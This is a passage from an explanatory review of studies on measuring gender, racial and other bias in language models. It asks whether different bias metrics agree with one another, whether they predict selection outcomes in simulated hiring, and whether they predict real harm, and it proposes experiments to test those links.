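If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, a study would observe a correlation of only 0.48. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain most of Lum and colleagues' results, because each skew score averages many outputs, sometimes 1,200 or more, and has a standard error of only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The neutrality scores are less trustworthy because unequal sample sizes made some models look more biased than others.

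Results on the longer tasks also failed to predict one another. Averaged over the three metrics, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. All three tasks are representation counts that use the same occupations and the same rule for assigning gender. Because a count from bedtime stories barely predicts a count from user profiles, it is a weak basis for predicting anything less similar, such as a hiring decision.

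The correlations between the short test and the longer tasks stayed low when Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts. They ran ten versions of the short test and ten of each longer task on the three Llama 2 models, this time calculating the correlations across occupations. Results varied more between versions of the short test than between versions of any one longer task.

Lum and colleagues found that one measure does not predict another, and that neither has a demonstrated link to harm. This does not show that the counts from stories are correct and the short test is wrong. The researchers describe their tasks as closer to realistic use, but they did not validate them with teachers, parents or product designers, or study any effect on readers.

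### Studies that found agreement

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that earlier studies found weak links because they used one metric for the model and another for the task. They used a single metric throughout. Their material was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. For each occupation,

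selection bias = rate of choosing it when the pronoun is male − rate when the pronoun is female

They first calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers as continuations of the text. They then presented the same sentences as multiple-choice questions, with or without worked examples. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

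Sivakumar and colleagues added up to 100 worked examples to Llama 3 8B's prompt, some following the stereotypes and some contradicting them, and the correlation stayed at or above 0.90. For questions about other characteristics, the lowest correlation was 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socio-economic status, but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

These correlations compare occupations within each model, so they don't show whether the first score would help someone choose between models. The study's average scores allow a rough check. These averages ignore the direction of each occupation's bias, and lower values are better.

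| Model | Bias from answer probabilities | Bias with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

Llama 3 70B is the least biased on both measures. But Llama 3 8B is last on one measure and second on the other, and the rank correlation across the four models is only 0.4. Four models are too few to establish much either way, but the example shows that two measures can correlate at 0.94 within models and still rank the models differently. The study also reports results without worked examples, but its figures for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, which looks like a copying error.

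The correlation can also be high even when the amount of bias changes a lot. With the worked examples, Llama 3 70B's average bias halved, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same. The pattern can change too. When Sivakumar and colleagues began Llama 3 8B's prompt with statements that reversed the usual stereotypes, such as that most flautists are men, the correlation became negative. An employer who gives the model unusual instructions can't assume that the original scores still apply.

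Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested a link between word associations and decisions. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. In the version for language models, the prompt gives two names and a list of words, and the model writes one of the names beside each word. If the names are Julia and Ben and the words concern weddings and offices, then

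association score = share of Julia's words about weddings + share of Ben's words about offices − 1

Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. If the model assigns five wedding words and one office word to Julia, and the other two wedding words and six office words to Ben, the score is 5/6 + 6/8 − 1, or about 0.58. The score is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is complete.

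In the matching decision task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommends who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias for 19 in the word task and 19 in the decision task.

GPT-4 treated groups almost alike on a more direct test, the 70 decision questions that Tamkin and colleagues wrote. But when it had to recommend one candidate for an executive post and another for a secretarial one, it more often recommended the white candidate for the executive post. A word-association score might therefore predict biased decisions that a simpler audit misses.

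To measure the link, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. An increase in the association score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, with a confidence interval of about 2.1 to 3.4. If the model made such decisions half the time at a score of 0, it would make them 73 per cent of the time at a score of 1. The word task also predicted these decisions better than an embedding-based score did.

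### How far shared test items explain the agreement

Both studies found agreement between tasks that had a lot in common. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences, occupations and pair of possible answers in both tasks. Their result resembles a reliability check in which a teacher gives a class two versions of one exam. A high correlation shows that scores are stable when the format changes, but not that they predict how well the pupils will do a job.

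The sentences also leave out most of what a real task would include. In half of them, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either occupation, so the model has little except the stereotype to base its answer on. With three worked examples, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 45.9 per cent on these ambiguous sentences and 5.6 per cent on those with only one correct answer. A recruiter gives the model a whole résumé, which is closer to the sentences with one correct answer.

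Bai and colleagues put both tasks in a single prompt, which creates a different problem. When GPT-4 made its decision, the text it was continuing already included its own list of paired words. If it had just written "Julia" beside "wedding", that alone could have made it more likely to send Julia to the wedding workshop. They combined the tasks to get a decision for each association score, as psychologists do with individual people. But with this design, they can't separate a lasting tendency of the model from the influence of its previous answer.

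Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but the bias in their decisions was unrelated to size. They tested the link between associations and decisions directly only on GPT-4, so it isn't known whether models with higher association scores make more biased decisions.

Some of the decisions also have little connection to harm. In one, the model decides which of two preschool children, one Black and one white, should draw the word "painful" and which the word "joyful". A consistent pattern would reveal a stereotype, but the decision would not deny anyone a job, a loan or a place at school.

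Tests that share material can still disagree. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) compares two ways of measuring the same set of biases, one based on word probabilities and the other on whether one sentence follows from another. The results differed significantly, even with identical definitions of bias. The high correlations in *Bias after Prompting* are therefore a real finding about those tests, even though the tests are so similar.

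Larger changes to the task can change the results greatly. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues gave seven models seven kinds of task about nine types of identity, including caste and accent. Their stereotype score is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that match a stereotype, so 0.5 means no preference. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when it had to choose which person should receive authority or resources, but 0.57 when it completed sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged which of two situations was more plausible, so most of its answers went against the stereotype.

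According to the paper's abstract, models resist stereotypes in direct questions but reproduce them in indirect ones. GPT-5.4-mini's scores on these two tasks show the opposite pattern. It also refused 22.9 per cent of the direct decisions but only 1.6 per cent of the sentence completions, so the two scores are based on different selections of prompts. The data better support a more modest conclusion, that a score from one task can't replace a score from another.

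Broader safety tests have a similar problem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tests 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scores the responses with all five benchmarks' methods. The scoring methods caused more variation in the scores than the prompts did. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete kinds of misuse, such as fraud, but not for hate, where the verdict depends more on context.

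Researchers could test how much the shared material matters by reducing it in stages. They could measure bias on one set of sentences and use the score to predict bias on new sentences about the same occupations, then on sentences about new occupations, and finally on a different task such as writing references. If the correlation fell sharply at the first stage, the original agreement came from the particular sentences. If it lasted through the final stage, that would be evidence that the score predicts bias outside its own test.

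### From scores to selections

A matched audit seems closer to measuring harm than a word-association test because it tests how a model evaluates candidates. But when places are limited, a candidate's outcome depends on how their score ranks against the others. An employer with one vacancy interviews only the few highest-scoring applicants and rejects the rest, whether they missed the cutoff by one point or by fifty.

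Cyberey and colleagues tested whether common bias metrics predict who gets selected. They had ten open models, with between 1.1 billion and 70 billion parameters, score candidates in two tasks. They then simulated many rounds of selection, in which the highest-scoring candidates took the places. The outcome was the allocation gap, which they calculated in two ways:

allocation gap = share of group A selected − share of group B selected

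allocation gap among the qualified = share of group A's qualified candidates selected − share of group B's

In the résumé task, each model judged whether a candidate suited one of four jobs, such as financial analyst or retail worker. Each job had six invented résumés, two at each of three quality levels, and each candidate's name signalled one of eight combinations of race and gender. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Each of 1,800 simulated rounds included one candidate from each group, with white men as the reference group.

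In the essay task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5. The writers were native speakers, who served as the reference group, and students from ten Asian countries or territories. The essays were real and not matched across groups, so a gap in scores could partly reflect the quality of the writing.

Cyberey and colleagues compared four metrics. The average score gap is the difference between two groups' mean scores, which is how many matched audits report their results. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance measure how much the groups' whole distributions of scores differ. The fourth metric, the rank-biserial correlation, compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other:

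rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A's candidate scores higher − share in which B's does

It is 1 if every candidate in group A outscores every candidate in group B, and 0 if the two groups win equally often. The table shows how closely each metric tracked the allocation gaps.

| Metric | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified only |
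|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average score gap barely predicted the allocation gap. Their correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of résumés selected rose from one to five out of eight. The average score gap was also a poor guide for choosing a model, because it often ranked models with larger allocation gaps as fairer. It understated the disadvantage of white women and overstated that of Hispanic men.

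Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because of how their scores were distributed. The essay grades were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while most résumé scores were bunched towards the top, with a few very low ones. Those low scores pull down a group's average, even though the candidates who received them had no chance of selection.

For example, two groups of four candidates compete for two places, and each group has an average score of 75.

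| | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Average score gap | Rank-biserial correlation | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 96, 95, 94, 15 | 78, 76, 74, 72 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 95, 91, 60, 54 | 80, 76, 73, 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In both cases the average gap is zero, yet group A takes both places, and the allocation gap is 50 percentage points. The rank-biserial correlation detects the difference in case 1, where A's candidates win 12 of the 16 comparisons, but not in case 2, where each group wins eight. It counts every comparison equally, including those between candidates far from being selected, so it can miss such a gap when only the top of the ranking matters.

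Another, simpler reason the metric did so well in the study is that it summarises the same ranks the simulated employer used to select candidates. Suppose each round had only two candidates, one from group A and one from group B, and a single place. The allocation gap and the rank-biserial correlation would then both equal the share of rounds that A wins minus the share that B wins. With eight groups, the two are no longer identical, but they are still closely related.

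The average gap's failure in the résumé task is more informative than the rank-biserial correlation's success. The average gap was computed from the same scores as the simulated selections, which should have made them easier to predict, yet it still failed. The rank-biserial correlation's success shows that it can summarise a simulated selection, but doesn't establish that it can predict what happens at a real employer.

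An auditor who knows how a company uses the scores can simulate the selection, with a realistic pool of applicants and the actual number of places, and report the allocation gap instead of using either metric to predict it. The metrics are more useful when nobody yet knows how many places there will be or how strong the applicants are.

### When people act on the output

In most organisations, a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. That person might correct the model's bias, ignore it or add to it. Cyberey and colleagues cite studies in which Green and Chen found that algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions and increased racial disparities. They also cite evidence that people rely more on a model when the task seems objective or the subject is unfamiliar.

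Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

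This experiment supports part of the link between matched audits and harm, because it suggests that human review may not remove the difference when a model's recommendations favour one group. But the researchers chose how biased the simulated system was, so the study doesn't show that an audit score for a real model predicts the decisions people make with it. To test that, researchers would need to compare the decisions people make with several real models that have different audit results.

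OpenAI has studied conversations closer to everyday use. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, drew on millions of chats and tested how six of the company's models responded when only the user's name changed. The study covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial groups. There were too many answers for people to read, so a language model judged whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes, and human raters checked a sample. Fewer than 1 per cent of the differences linked to names reflected such stereotypes. The rate was higher in older models and in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

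The study is a matched audit on realistic prompts, with the user's name as the cue. The models tended to give a story's main character the gender that the user's name suggested, so a representation count can depend on the user, and a count from prompts with no user name would miss this. But the outcome measured was still a judgement about the text, with no follow-up of users to find out whether a different answer led to a worse application, a lower salary or a changed opinion.

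Judging the text also requires considering how serious a stereotype is. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) compares how strongly Dutch-language models prefer stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people with how harmful human raters consider each one. The correlations were all below 0.12, and the largest explained less than 1.5 per cent of the variation. A strong preference for a stereotype therefore doesn't indicate that the stereotype is serious. The models' scores may still be right, but a total that counts all stereotypes equally is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

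### What a direct test would require

None of these studies scores the same models with both a representation count and a matched audit and compares both scores with harm to real people. They test separate links, such as from one task to another, from scores to simulated selections, or from recommendations to human choices. Strong correlations at every link would not guarantee a strong correlation between a measure and harm. For example, if the correlation is 0.7 at each of three links, and the first step is related to the last only through those links, the overall correlation is about 0.34.

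A direct test across models would need about 29 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Few organisations use that many models for the same job. Companies that use different models also differ in their applicants, instructions and managers, and any of these differences could produce or hide a correlation.

An experiment within a single organisation would be more practical. An employer could randomly assign vacancies to one of two screening models that showed different gaps in a matched audit. If the audit predicts harm, the model with the larger gap should also produce a larger difference in interview rates between equally qualified groups. The employer would need to protect applicants, for instance by having a second reviewer read every rejected application, and to record each decision as it stood before that review.

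A representation count has to be tested against a different outcome, because the main concern is what readers come to believe. Researchers could give some school classes stories in which half the engineers are women and other classes stories in which few are, and later ask the children which jobs they could imagine doing. Lum and colleagues call for this kind of research with human participants. The stories should describe the women and men in the same way, or researchers could mistake an effect of the portrayal for an effect of the number of women.
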